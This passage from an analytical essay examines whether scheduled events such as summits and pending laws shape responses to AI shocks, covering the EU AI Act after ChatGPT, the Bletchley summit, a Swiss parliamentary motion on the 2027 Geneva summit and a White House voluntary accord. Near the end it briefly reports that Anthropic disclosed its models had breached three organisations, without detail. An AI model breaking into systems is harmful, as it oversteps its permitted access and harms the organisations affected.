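| Type of window | What would reveal it | What Howlett found |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Mentions rise around political events | Throne speeches correlated with all six issues, budgets with five and first ministers' conferences with four |
| Spillover | Related issues rise together | A strong link between Native affairs and the constitution (0.52), a weak one between acid rain and nuclear power (0.10), none between drugs and capital punishment |
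| Discretionary | Mentions follow newspaper coverage or worsening conditions | Newspapers clearly led Parliament only on capital punishment, by two months (0.34); crime rates weakly led mentions of drugs |
| Random | Mentions show no regular cycle | None; all six issues had cycles, the shortest of four months and the longest of 30 |

Total mentions of the six issues also rose in the months before and just after elections. Howlett concluded that routine windows are the most common and that random ones are rare, as Kingdon had thought.

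The evidence for routine windows is consistent but modest. The correlations with throne speeches run from 0.12 to 0.22, so the speeches account for about 1 to 5 percent of the variation in mentions.

The evidence against random windows is weaker. Howlett used spectral analysis, which breaks a series of numbers into cycles of different lengths. If mentions occurred at random, no cycle would stand out. But the House of Commons takes long breaks at the same times every year, so mentions of almost anything would show a yearly or half-yearly cycle. An accident could cause a large burst of mentions without removing that cycle. The period includes the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and spectral analysis cannot show whether mentions of nuclear power jumped after either.

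Howlett warns that six issues is a small sample and that random windows may exist elsewhere. He also notes that many issues reach the agenda and disappear before a government acts on them. The political scientist Stuart Soroka published a critique the following year, and Howlett (1999) replied in the same journal issue.

The study supports only half of the third view. It shows that a political calendar creates regular openings, but it does not test whether a shock has more effect when an opening is near. Researchers could probably test this with Howlett's data, for instance by checking whether an accident shortly before a throne speech led to more mentions than one shortly after.

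### ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is the clearest example of a shock arriving during a process already under way. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal regulated AI by its use, so a system that screens job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter would not. It had no good way to regulate a general-purpose model, which can do both tasks and thousands of others.

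Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, traces how legislators filled this gap.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | The Future of Life Institute and others warn that the proposal does not cover general-purpose AI |
| November 2021 | Slovenia, chairing the Council of member states, suggests that such AI may need separate treatment |
| 2022 | France, the next chair, proposes separate rules |
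| Late 2022 | Member states agree on some obligations for providers, at about the time ChatGPT comes out |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts a tiered set of rules for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a deal |

Under the final law, providers of general-purpose models must supply technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though open-source providers have lighter duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must also test them for dangerous weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks.

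Uuk thinks ChatGPT made an already known gap politically impossible to ignore. He has a stake in this history, because he works for the Future of Life Institute and helped to shape these provisions. But two governments had raised the problem before the public had heard of ChatGPT, which supports his main point that the gap was already known.

In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) give ChatGPT a larger role. They write that its popularity surprised legislators, and that the Parliament's text of June 2023 was the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI. Several governments, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged the Parliament's position that autumn. General-purpose AI became one of the most disputed subjects, and negotiators reached agreement on it on 8 December after a 36-hour session.

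Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer's study of the stories about AI in the Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024 seems to contradict the idea that ChatGPT had much effect there. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the German research institute CAIS (not the Center for AI Safety), reports that the stories hardly changed, even after ChatGPT came out. Throughout the period, members described AI as something governments can control and called for coordinated regulation.

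Both accounts can be true, because a parliament can add a chapter to a law without changing its general beliefs about the subject. Members who already thought AI needed rules did not need a new story when a new kind of AI appeared. The discussion of particular risks could also have changed while the broader stories stayed the same. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025), a study of EU policy documents and media articles around the same events, found an emphasis on specific concerns, such as cybersecurity and unequal access to computing power.

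The stable stories are evidence against one version of the shock view, in which a dramatic event makes unworried people worry. In this case, ChatGPT seems to have changed how legislators acted on beliefs they already held.

Without ChatGPT, the law would probably still have placed some duties on general-purpose models, since member states were agreeing on these when ChatGPT came out. It is much less certain that the law would have included the special rules for the most capable models. Those rules survived opposition from several large countries while chatbots had wide public attention, and might well have failed with less attention.

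If the AI Act had not already been in negotiation, lawmakers responding to the same alarm would have had to start with a new proposal. The Act took about 32 months to go from proposal to deal. At that pace, a law proposed on the day ChatGPT came out would have reached a deal in July 2025, five months after the Paris summit. By then many governments were more interested in competing on AI than in restraining it, so the law would probably have been weaker.

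The negotiation gave legislators a draft and a series of votes at which to amend it, although it was not quite a scheduled event because nobody knew in 2021 when it would end.

### How the alarms of 2023 led to Bletchley

The Bletchley summit depended on shocks even more, because it probably would not have happened without them. It opened eleven months after ChatGPT came out, and reporters knew of the plan by early June 2023.

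The summit was announced too soon after the extinction statement for the statement alone to have caused it. The longer series of events that began with ChatGPT's release, including the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, explains it better. Of these events, only ChatGPT's release was a shock in the strict sense, and it created the interest that the later warnings drew on.

If ChatGPT had not appeared when it did, a British prime minister might still have hosted a conference on AI, but it would more likely have been about research and investment. A meeting of governments to discuss losing control of AI would probably have seemed eccentric.

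It is harder to say what would have happened without the summit. Leaders would still have made speeches and met company heads. But officials from 28 governments, including China's, would have had no reason to agree on a common text by 1 November, and it is unclear who would have commissioned an international scientific report. The United States and Britain might have set up their safety institutes anyway, though perhaps later.

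The summits that followed Bletchley in turn kept bringing governments together after the alarm of 2023 had faded, but their subject changed. This suggests that when a shock starts a series of meetings, later hosts can still change what the meetings are about.

### The Swiss motion on the Geneva summit

The date of the next summit, in Geneva in June 2027, was already set when a shock arrived. cash.ch's *Schweiz möchte KI-Gipfel 2027 ausrichten* reported that Switzerland decided in June 2025 to seek the event, which it wanted to use to show its strength in research and innovation. On 8 July 2026, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, told reporters that he would regret it if the risks of AI were at the centre of the summit. cash.ch's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* adds that he wanted companies to earn certificates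 for good practice and hoped to avoid excessive regulation.

The first disclosures had no visible effect on this plan. In August the government still made innovation one of the summit's two main themes. According to PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027*, the government also put Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of preparations. In mid-September, when the debate over the pace of AI was at a peak, Rösti told Blick (2026) that he did not want to stifle innovation.

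Pressure then came from parliament, where members of the National Council, the larger chamber, presented a joint motion on 2 October with sponsors from all six parliamentary groups. The motion's title, given in Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, calls for international AI safety "with a Swiss claim to leadership". The sponsors argued that being a good host was not enough, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. They wanted the summit to focus on extreme risks and produce results that others could verify, rather than declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*.

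The motion would instruct the government to work at the summit towards common minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. The government would also have to support an international network for independent testing and verification, and strengthen Swiss technical projects in this field. By early October, 30 members of the two chambers had founded a parliamentary group on AI, according to inside-it.ch's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026).

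In a reply published on 19 November, the government said it was ready to accept the motion but gave no reasons, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. The National Council has to vote next and had not done so by late November. The other chamber must also agree before the motion binds the government, which leaves limited time before June.

Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues had asked the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty to control severe risks. inside-it.ch's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November that the government opposed this motion, though it shared part of the concern. The government was therefore willing to work towards standards but would not commit to seeking a treaty.

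Gerhard Andrey, a Green sponsor of the joint motion, wrote in a column for inside-it.ch that the government had grown keener after hesitating at first, and now spoke about the summit more ambitiously. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his description fits the change from Rösti's remark in July to the reply in November.

It is less certain that the break-ins caused the change. News reports of the motion quote its sponsors on rapidly improving AI, automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, but not on Hugging Face. The motion also followed September's calls for a slowdown, so the effect of the incidents is hard to separate from that of the warnings. Some members would probably have asked for more attention to safety in any year, but all six groups, from the Greens to Rösti's own right-wing party, would have been less likely to agree without the summer's bad news.

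The schedule's role is clearer. The leading AI companies are American and Chinese, and Rösti has said that the United States will not wait for Swiss advice, so without the summit Swiss parliamentarians could have expressed concern but would have had little to ask for. The summit allowed them to ask their government to change the agenda of a meeting that other governments will attend.

### The White House accord

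Some responses to the events of 2026 were not tied to a summit or pending law. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The same month, 22 heads of state and government called for stricter international oversight of advanced AI. Reich (2026), in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, notes that critics warned of a sham solution.

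The accord shows that a shock can quickly prompt a response without a scheduled event, although this response has no legal force. The companies signed it less than 11 weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, when the Geneva summit was still almost nine months away.

The White House accord is better compared with the company commitments made in Seoul than with the AI Act, which is binding law. The Seoul commitments were also voluntary, but they had the Paris summit as a deadline, while the accord had no similar deadline. Much of this difference would disappear if the companies and the government set a date for the first audits.

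Trump's dismissal of AI risk also explains the accord's weakness better than the lack of a schedule does. He had called the warnings about AI a hoax, and he would hardly have signed binding rules at a long-planned meeting either. The calendar did have some influence on the accord, because the midterm elections were five weeks away and voters wanted regulation. An upcoming election can give a president a reason to be seen acting even though it provides no forum for negotiation.

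### Displacement, delay and the choice of cases

A shock may displace the planned agenda instead of making it more urgent. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to protect fundamental rights better, but Gstrein and colleagues find that most of the final provisions still concern product safety and consumer protection. Negotiators spent much of their time on ChatGPT, which may have contributed to this outcome, though nobody has shown that it did.

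The Geneva summit could suffer in the same way. If a chatbot contributed to several deaths in the spring of 2027, ministers might spend their two days on child protection. That is a reasonable subject, but it would push extreme risks off the programme, just as the events of 2026 may have put them on it. Velasco and colleagues propose reserving part of every summit for advanced AI, which would limit the damage.

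A distant date can also give governments an excuse to wait. Rösti told an industry forum in September that the aim for Geneva was a joint declaration, which governments would develop further a year later. They could then postpone the work again at the following summit, in the United Arab Emirates. Andrey argues against this delay in his column, saying he wants the Geneva summit to make the difference, rather than the next one or the one after.

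The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which is a long time in a field where models change every few months.

On the other hand, the Commission gained its powers to demand information and impose fines three days after Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. At the AI Act's pace, a law proposed in response to the break-ins would reach the same stage in late 2031. Whether the Commission uses its powers in response to the incidents will be a good test of how useful the schedule was.

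The third view's most serious weakness is its choice of cases. All three involve both a shock and a date, so we cannot tell from them what either would have achieved alone. The table sorts the main AI examples by the two variables in the equation.

| | A relevant date was approaching | No relevant date |
|---|---|---|
| Recent shock | AI Act rules on general-purpose models; Swiss motion | White House accord |
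| No recent shock | Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits | Ordinary weeks |

Bletchley has no clear place in the table, because it was scheduled in response to the shock. The Paris and New Delhi summits fit the third view, since they had dates but no recent accident and did little about risk. Seoul fits it badly, because it produced the most specific company commitments of the series even though the OpenAI board crisis had ended six months earlier and had revealed no danger from AI. This suggests that a scheduled summit can sometimes achieve a good deal without a fresh shock, at least while officials still remember the last one.

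Analysts also risk finding a scheduled event to match every shock. The Bletchley and Geneva summits open about 190 weeks apart, and about 90 percent of the days between them fall within the year before another summit. Anyone who also counts G7 meetings, UN dialogues and elections will almost always find a scheduled event to credit.

In a fair test, researchers would choose the forum and the time limit in advance. They would then track every AI incident above a certain size, including forgotten ones, and compare the responses when the forum was due to meet soon with the responses when it was not.
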